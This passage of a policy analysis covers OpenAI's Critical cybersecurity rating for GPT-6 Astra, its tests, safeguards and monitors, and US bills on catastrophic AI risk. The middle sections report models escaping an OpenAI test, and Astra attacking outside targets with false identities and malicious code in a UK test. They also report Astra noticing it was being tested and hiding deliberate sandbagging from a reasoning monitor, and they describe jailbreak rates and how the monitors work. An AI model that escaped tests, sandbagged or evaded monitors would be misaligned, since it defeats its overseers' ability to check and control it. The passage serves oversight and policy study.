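In July 2026, Anthropic also resolved an ambiguity in its automated-research threshold in the way that demands less of the company. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly progress from a ninefold improvement to a threefold one, and AI systems doing research bring it back to ninefold. Automation has doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold improvement equals two successive threefold ones. But the overall rate is no higher than before the shortage, so the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend does not show. That is fair, but a regulator worried about how much of the work humans still understand would want to know about the doubling.

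Some revisions made the rules stricter. Google DeepMind added a Tracked level that covers biological attacks too small for its Critical level, and raised the security it recommends for models that reach its misuse thresholds. Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

### Should companies judge their own models?

At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but leadership can reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk reports. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomed Google DeepMind's new thresholds but criticized the company's continued reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

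Companies can change their own safety rules when following them becomes burdensome. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework, most of which dates to 2023, as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. The people who apply the rules can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

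Companies can argue that they learn of new capabilities first. OpenAI reached its initial conclusion about Astra after a few days of internal tests and published it the next day, while the model was still unreleased. A government agency without access to the company's systems could not have known. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks without weakening the rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and imposed stricter security on research, all at considerable cost.

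This reply justifies letting companies run the first tests and requiring them to report the results quickly, but not letting them decide alone how much risk the public should bear, because an outside body could decide this once it had the evidence. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its policy recommends that third parties eventually determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. For now, the policy guarantees a full outside review only if a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits important information.

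GovAI defends Anthropic's retreat, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company would not keep. That is true of a voluntary document, but it is also a reason not to rely on voluntary documents for the most important commitments. Legal requirements have already led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation again after dropping it. In May 2026, the company published a separate framework that includes this danger, to show how it complies with the EU's Code and California law (OpenAI, 2026).

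## GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, as Critical in cybersecurity. It released the model two days later.

### What the Critical definition requires

OpenAI says a model can reach the cyber threshold in either of two ways. It can use software tools, "without human intervention", to produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

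An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break into a system. A model doesn't qualify if it can only repeat published attacks, because the flaws must be zero-days, or if it needs an expert to steer it. Hardened systems have several layers of defense, so an attacker usually has to find several flaws and combine them. The Preparedness Framework warns that one person able to break into any software could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

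The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how to test whether a system is "hardened". When OpenAI announced the rating, it paraphrased the first condition as exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than the original because it allows a person to intervene occasionally.

### How the older cyber tests ran out

In a capture-the-flag exercise, contestants prove they have broken into a vulnerable system by retrieving text hidden on it. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, from December 2025. Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the growing risk to models' ability to work for long periods, which lets them attack by brute force. He thought any defended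 environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily".

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By September, it had retired its internal capture-the-flag test and another test for the High level, CVE-Bench, because both were saturated, meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer show which of them was more capable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, describes the replacements and includes tests by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. The ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous leading model.

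| Test | Task | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web code | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in browsers, operating systems and other programs | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code | 99.2% within four attempts; Sol 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22; Sol 1 |
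| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226; Sol 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 at least once; Sol 6 |

Two of the new tests could barely distinguish a better model from Astra. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI warns that the ExploitBench score may be inflated because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then took control of the program using a different published flaw that it remembered. This takes skill, but a score that includes such cases overstates Astra's ability to find unknown flaws.

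### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI took 25 days to move from its August 7 finding of "cannot rule out" to a definite Critical rating. The company attributes the change to the whole body of evidence, but tests built on known flaws could not have established the rating, because the first condition for Critical requires unknown flaws.

Some of the missing evidence came from a new internal version of ExploitBench, which used 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target far more often than Sol. It also found and used two zero-day flaws that the testers had not planted.

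The most direct evidence came from trials on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

In the browser trial, Astra combined several unknown flaws and ran commands on the computer outside the browser's protective sandbox. This took 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public release's defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which it did in another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the names of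 the products.

These trials fit the words "zero-day" and "without human intervention" well. They are weaker evidence for "many" systems, since they covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results strengthen the case for "many", because Astra also found zero-day flaws in mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber.

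OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", which the framework does not define. A strict reader could therefore argue that Astra did not quite meet the definition of Critical. Rating it Critical was still the better decision, because a model may be able to do more than tests show, and attackers have more time than evaluators. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer the lower rating, which makes its finding more credible.

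### Safeguards during development

Astra could do harm before its release if it escaped from a test or if someone stole it. Other models had already escaped from an OpenAI test in the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company had turned off its production safeguards for that test, as its procedure required. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. But evaluators have to remove refusals to measure a model's full abilities, so they can't rely on production safeguards to keep a test safe.

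OpenAI instead restricted the test environments. It encrypted Astra's weights, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. OpenAI designed its network controls so that a break-in at one point would not open a path to the internet. It also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If a serious breach seems likely, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to break an operating system, but a model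 that already has access can copy a password in seconds. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Astra also had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it, and the company restricted their use of it at first. OpenAI had paused a large training run for future versions of Astra and resumed it on August 28.

### Who could use the full capability

OpenAI planned its release safeguards around three kinds of disaster: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. A person might cause one with Astra's help, or Astra might cause one by acting without authorization.

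The model's own refusals are the first layer of protection against misuse. OpenAI tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in a fixed set, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, a person with ten such prompts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra.

OpenAI therefore added classifiers that check conversations and block dangerous answers, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Four outside companies tried to break the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits and added protections against them.

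A separate monitor looks for unauthorized actions by Astra itself and can pause or end a task. For some requests through OpenAI's API, however, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the model, because nothing in the requests identifies them as part of the same conversation.

The public version of Astra helps with defensive work such as reviewing and patching code but refuses to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its program for defenders whose identity and purpose it has checked.

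With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that required writing such an exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their defenses, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

OpenAI told reporters that these limits would also prevent some legitimate security work, and its monitors may interrupt tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. An organization outside the program has to wait for others to find its flaws or look for them with a weaker model.

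### Did the framework allow the release?

In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which models are "unsafe to be released publicly", but OpenAI released a model with that rating to the public nine months later.

The framework's text is less strict than that description. It requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and at release. OpenAI's leadership and internal safety group judged that Astra's safeguards did this, based on an internal report that the system card summarizes.

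OpenAI's justification is that the Critical rating describes what Astra can do, while the safeguards determine what most people can get it to do. The results for Daybreak Blue support this, since an ordinary user gets very little of the capability that led to the rating. The argument fails if someone finds a reliable jailbreak or steals an approved account or the model's weights.

OpenAI's actions are harder to reconcile with two other passages in the framework. One is the instruction to "halt further development" until a Critical standard exists. After pausing training for two weeks, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could argue that the instruction did not apply until it rated Astra Critical on September 1, and that by then it had described the safeguards such a model needed. But Astra was already dangerous before it was rated. If "cannot rule out" counts as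 reaching a threshold, as it has for biological weapons, OpenAI should have stopped development on August 7 until the standard existed.

OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when it released Astra. Although OpenAI had not promised an update, one would have been the natural place to set the Critical standard.

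The September post lists aims. For example, safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems. It sets no limit on the number of jailbreaks or on a monitor's reaction time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that "sufficiently minimize" was vague enough to serve as the standard for any level of danger. OpenAI then used the phrase for both High and Critical, so outsiders can see that Astra's safeguards are stronger than Sol's but can't check whether they are strong enough.

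### What outside testers and critics said

The release depended partly on evidence that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting target nearby that they were not authorized to attack. Astra never tried to attack it, while OpenAI's published rates of attempted attacks for Sol, another of its models, range from 48% to 60%. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents Astra's result as a sign of better alignment.

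The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a similar test. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods included inventing false identities and offering malicious code to open-source projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

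Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behavior. The 12% is less alarming if Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake. The same uncertainty makes OpenAI's result of zero weaker evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's output showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to acknowledge that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

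Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of bad intent, is also less informative than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. In one experiment, researchers told both models to sandbag (deliberately do badly on) a test and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

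OpenAI had to instruct Astra to behave this way, and found no sign that the model can hide complex reasoning in unrelated text. But Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks it disliked.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would undermine findings that a model falls below a threshold, such as OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had not reached Critical in biology. It would not undermine the Critical rating, because a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming.

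The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* largely accepts the cyber rating but calls several of OpenAI's claims about alignment unjustified, and suggests that some of the apparently better behavior could be a warning sign. The evidence supports treating the two kinds of claim differently, because experts can rerun Astra's exploits to confirm that they work, while good behavior in a test is less convincing when the model may detect that it is being tested.

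## US state laws and the FRONTIER Act

While company frameworks start from what a model can do, American legislators have mostly started from how many people could die or how much property could be lost. California's SB 1047 took this approach in 2024, and later state bills adjusted it. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, takes the approach furthest.

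Legislators first set a threshold of harm, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. They then place duties on developers whose models could contribute to harm that large, usually through one of a few listed causes, such as a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack.

Courts already know how to count deaths and dollar losses, and thresholds based on them don't go out of date when models improve. Legislators who set these thresholds also decide publicly how much harm is too much, a value judgment that the Seoul commitments left to each company. But a safety law has to work before anyone is hurt, so someone must still predict from test results whether a model could contribute to a disaster, and California and New York leave that prediction to the developer.

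Legislators set much lower thresholds for harm than the companies do. A poison attack that killed 60 people in a subway station would count as catastrophic under California law but would fall far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### SB 1047 and the objection about small models

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, used the term "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. Other grave threats to public safety counted if they were of comparable severity. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

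Under the bill, a developer could not release a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Covered models were those that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting.

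Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, as the drug-discovery tool that designed poisons had already shown. But his objection applies to the compute filter rather than the definition of harm. A small biology model could easily be capable of contributing to critical harm as SB 1047 defined it, and the bill would have missed it only because of its size and cost. Without the filter, every university laboratory that trains a protein model would have had to consider whether the model might cause mass casualties. Executive Order 14110 had offered a compromise by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but neither California nor New York adopted it.

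### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Like SB 1047, it applies only above 10^26 operations, so his objection to the earlier bill applies to it too. The two bills differ in the burden they place on developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as the fuller regulatory proposal and traces key elements of SB 53 to a report by a California expert working group.

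| Bill or law | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | All developers of covered models | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Replaced by the amended version |
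| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Not law |

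A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the figure as more than 100 people, while an Assembly analysis of a later version gives it as more than 50. New York made the same change. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act with a figure of 100, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law follows California's figures.

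The first version of the RAISE Act also covered some models produced by distillation. This partly addressed Newsom's objection, because the act could have applied to a distilled model that cost only slightly more than $5 million to train. It still would not have applied to a small biology model trained from scratch.

The newer laws lowered the figure from 100 to 50, but they also made the consequences of meeting the definition milder. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act prohibited the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the term "catastrophic risk" and mainly require developers to explain how they deal with it, so a developer that honestly reports a large risk has not broken the law by creating it. Under SB 53, large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They also send the state's Office of Emergency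 Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months (Mayer Brown, 2025). BillTrack50 puts the maximum penalty at $1 million.

SB 53 combines harm figures with a list of dangerous capabilities. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes the law as limited to harm that comes about through one of four capabilities: helping to create a CBRN weapon, conducting a cyberattack, doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and evading the control of a developer or user. If a frontier model gave bad engineering advice that caused a bridge to collapse, the harm would not count, however many people died.

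*Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related state laws on frontier safety. It names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act's limits on state regulation.

### Catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They drew it from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

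The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. That work includes developing, storing, using and deploying a model. The definition therefore covers models that a company keeps for its own staff, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

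"Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes trivial ones, though the bill doesn't set a minimum probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to 20,000 deaths, and another is almost certain to contribute to 50. The first adds 20 expected deaths and could qualify as a catastrophic risk if a regulator considers 1 in 1,000 material. The second adds about 50 but does not qualify, because the definition requires more than 50. Any numerical threshold produces cases like this, and the drafters presumably accepted them because they wanted a number that a court could apply.

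Serious injuries count as much as deaths, although the bill does not define "serious". The only financial harm the definition covers is damage to property or its loss. Property includes intangible property, so stolen digital currency should qualify, but a fall in the value of shares does not. If a cyberattack shut down ports for a week, damaged cranes and ruined cargo would count toward the $1 billion, but the wages and sales that businesses lost might not.

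### Three routes to harm

The first route in the federal bill is giving help that is "not publicly available" with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The equivalent clause in California's SB 53 refers to expert-level assistance and does not include cyber weapons. That omission matters when a criminal uses a model to write a destructive computer worm and then launches it himself. SB 53's cyberattack clause applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it probably does not cover this case. The federal bill would cover it as help with a cyber weapon. SB 1047 had also covered attacks on critical infrastructure that people carried out with a model's instructions.

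The second route covers conduct that happens without meaningful human oversight or intervention and is either a cyberattack or would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The comparison with a person avoids the question of whether software can have criminal intent. But the meaning of "meaningful" is open to dispute. For example, an employee who approves 400 of an agent's actions an hour oversees it only nominally.

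The third route is evading the control of the developer or a user. It does not require a crime or a weapon, but the evasion must still carry a risk of harm above the threshold. A model that only copied itself to another company's servers would fit this route, though the size of the possible harm would depend on what the model could do from there.

### What the definition excludes

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information available in a "substantially similar form" outside a foundation model. The exclusion therefore covers a model reciting the symptoms of anthrax from an encyclopedia, but probably not one combining hints from 30 obscure papers into a working protocol, because the protocol did not already exist in that form.

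The words "other than a foundation model" also guard against risk creep, because developers can't cite each other's models as public sources of information. The first route lacks these words, so a developer could argue that weapons help is "publicly available" if anyone can get it from a model with published weights. Congress could remove this doubt by adding the phrase there too.

The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If US Cyber Command used a model in a lawful operation that destroyed $2 billion of an enemy's equipment, that would not make the model a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not mention foreign governments or the states, and it would not cover the actions of someone who stole the same model from a federal contractor.

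The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a ransomware gang used a model to translate its payment demands, the developer could argue that the attack would have succeeded without the model, but that argument would fail if the model had found the flaw that let the gang in. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the same three exclusions in SB 53.

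### A billion dollars in small thefts

The harm must also arise from "a single incident". In a hypothetical case, a frontier model runs a fraud operation without human oversight. It phones people in the cloned voices of their relatives and asks for emergency loans. Over 14 months it takes $1.2 billion from 48,000 victims, an average of $25,000 each.

The model's conduct fits the second route because the bill explicitly covers theft by false pretense. The $1.2 billion total also exceeds the $1 billion threshold. But if each call is a separate incident, the largest loss might be $900,000, less than a thousandth of the threshold, and the danger of such an operation would not count as a catastrophic risk. It would count if the model stole the $1.2 billion from one digital-currency exchange in a night. Such a theft is realistic, since hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in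 February 2025.

The bill does not define "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that one model following one plan is a single incident, however many people it robs. That argument would be much weaker if hundreds of unconnected gangs each used the model for their own frauds. SB 1047 counted damage from a "series of cyberattacks", which shows that legislators can write a rule for adding harms together.

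One argument for leaving slow harms out is that banks and the police can react after the first few hundred frauds, whereas nobody can react during an explosion. State and federal fraud laws also still apply. These reasons are weaker when the separate events look unrelated. If a model quietly corrupted dosing software and caused two deaths in each of 30 hospitals, each hospital might investigate only its own error, and nobody would notice that all 60 deaths had the same cause. A rule that combined incidents with the same cause over a year would cover both the frauds and the hospital deaths, but developers would then need to monitor for patterns of smaller incidents as well as for single disasters.

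### Critical safety incidents

Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- people lose control of a frontier model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

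The fourth kind does not count when it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Otherwise developers would have an incentive not to run such tests.

A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. SB 53 covers the same four kinds of incident, but counts theft of model weights or loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. The federal bill drops that condition.

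The condition matters in cases like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which nobody was physically hurt. The federal wording would probably have required OpenAI to report a loss of control, even though the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. OpenAI could argue that the loss of control did not count under California's wording. The federal version is better because a regulator learns more from a harmless escape than from one that has already killed someone.

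### Emergency orders

An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Because "present" describes the risk and not the disaster itself, a model that poses a catastrophic risk today arguably meets the definition even if any disaster is years away. On a literal reading, "imminent" therefore adds very little, though a court might give more weight to the word's ordinary meaning.

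The bill's strongest power depends on this definition. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, the developer has ten days, until March 11, to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide within 30 days, by April 10, and bears the burden of showing that the evidence is adequate. The provisional order lapses on April 15 at the latest, so the Secretary may have only five days after the decision to issue a final order with written findings. A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14, and each renewal of up to 90 days would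 need a new finding.

Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. They could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, and a person who did so willfully could face ten years in prison.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. Without this coverage, a company could distill a suspended model into a smaller one and use that instead.

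The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but the public would depend on one cabinet member, who could decline to act even after an independent assessor reported an imminent danger.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Such assessors would come from independent verification organizations licensed by the Under Secretary. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one. The assessor would judge whether the developer achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

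A hypothetical example shows how much this could permit. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion a year and a 10% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. At $13 million a life, close to the figure US transport regulators use, the attack would cost $130 billion, so the expected loss would be $13 billion a year. The model passes because its expected benefits exceed that loss.

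The test also compares totals and doesn't account for the value of adding another safeguard. If the company could halve the chance of an attack for $100 million, doing so would reduce expected losses by $6.5 billion. An assessor could recommend the safeguard as good practice, but the model would meet the definition of acceptable without it.

Supporters can reasonably reply that regulators approve medicines similarly, and that a fixed limit on risk might keep a model off the market even if its medical discoveries saved far more people than it endangered. However, patients can refuse a risky drug, and those who take it also get the benefit. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would have had no choice. Forecasts of benefits would also come largely from companies hoping to sell the model. A better rule would keep the comparison of benefits and risks, add a maximum tolerable risk, and require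 any safeguard whose benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still set their own capability thresholds. The Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and each framework would have to explain how the developer identifies thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act would define how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not what test result makes that harm foreseeable.

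### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other substantial changes. The Under Secretary would have to review this threshold at least every two years, considering advances in efficiency, but could only raise it.

This strengthens Newsom's objection. Because the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, a new model could match the dangerous abilities of one the law covers today and still fall below the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. Allowing increases sensibly keeps mediocre models from filling the system as training runs grow. But the bill also instructs the Under Secretary to choose a threshold that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, and the power only to raise it may not be enough to do that.

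### Replacing state laws

Under the July bill, states could no longer impose new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. They could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have limited the states for three years, but the July bill's limits have no end date.

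On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged the Senate in a letter to let states go further than federal law. They also asked for mandatory, independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits but only partly meets the demand for standards, and it would prevent states from adding their own standards in the areas it covers.

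A single federal rule would let companies report an escape faster, because they could report to one office without comparing several states' definitions. The federal bill also includes an emergency power that goes beyond anything in SB 53, and it would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations. But a permanent ban on state rules is hard to justify when the federal law's own compute threshold may soon miss dangerous models. The June draft's three-year limit would have forced Congress to reconsider the ban.

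### Rival federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would have the Department of Energy test them for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, scheming by a model, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and threats to critical infrastructure. The term also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labor markets, and attempts to cause any of these incidents.

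The list sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The 48,000 phone frauds would be easier to fit under a broad heading such as loss of control than under a $1 billion threshold, though only if the model had escaped its operators. This breadth creates uncertainty, because a company would have much more trouble deciding in advance whether a model might erode healthy labor markets than whether an attack might injure 50 people.

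The FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model unless the Secretary intervenes, while Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would allow release only if the developer participates in government testing. The testing program would start within 90 days of enactment, and the penalty for noncompliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The FRONTIER Act caps the penalty for most violations at $1 million a day, which is less than a quarter of the daily revenue of a company that only just qualifies as very large.

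A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, repeats Executive Order 14110's test of high performance at tasks that pose a "serious risk" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's definition has no minimum size or compute threshold, so it could cover the small, specialized models that Newsom mentioned. Like the order, it leaves "serious" vague. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* reports that developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release.

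### The bill blocked on September 29, 2026

The bill that failed on the Senate floor was Warner's later one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

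The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary deadline is 72 hours.

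Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork" of state laws. His first concern also applies to the FRONTIER Act, since its emergency orders begin with the Commerce Secretary and judges can review them only later. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and cosponsor of Warner's bill, asked why anyone would expect companies approaching record stock offerings to regulate themselves. The same day, technology executives signed a voluntary statement at the White House that left each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

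Cruz was working on a separate catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In early September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it within a week. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29.

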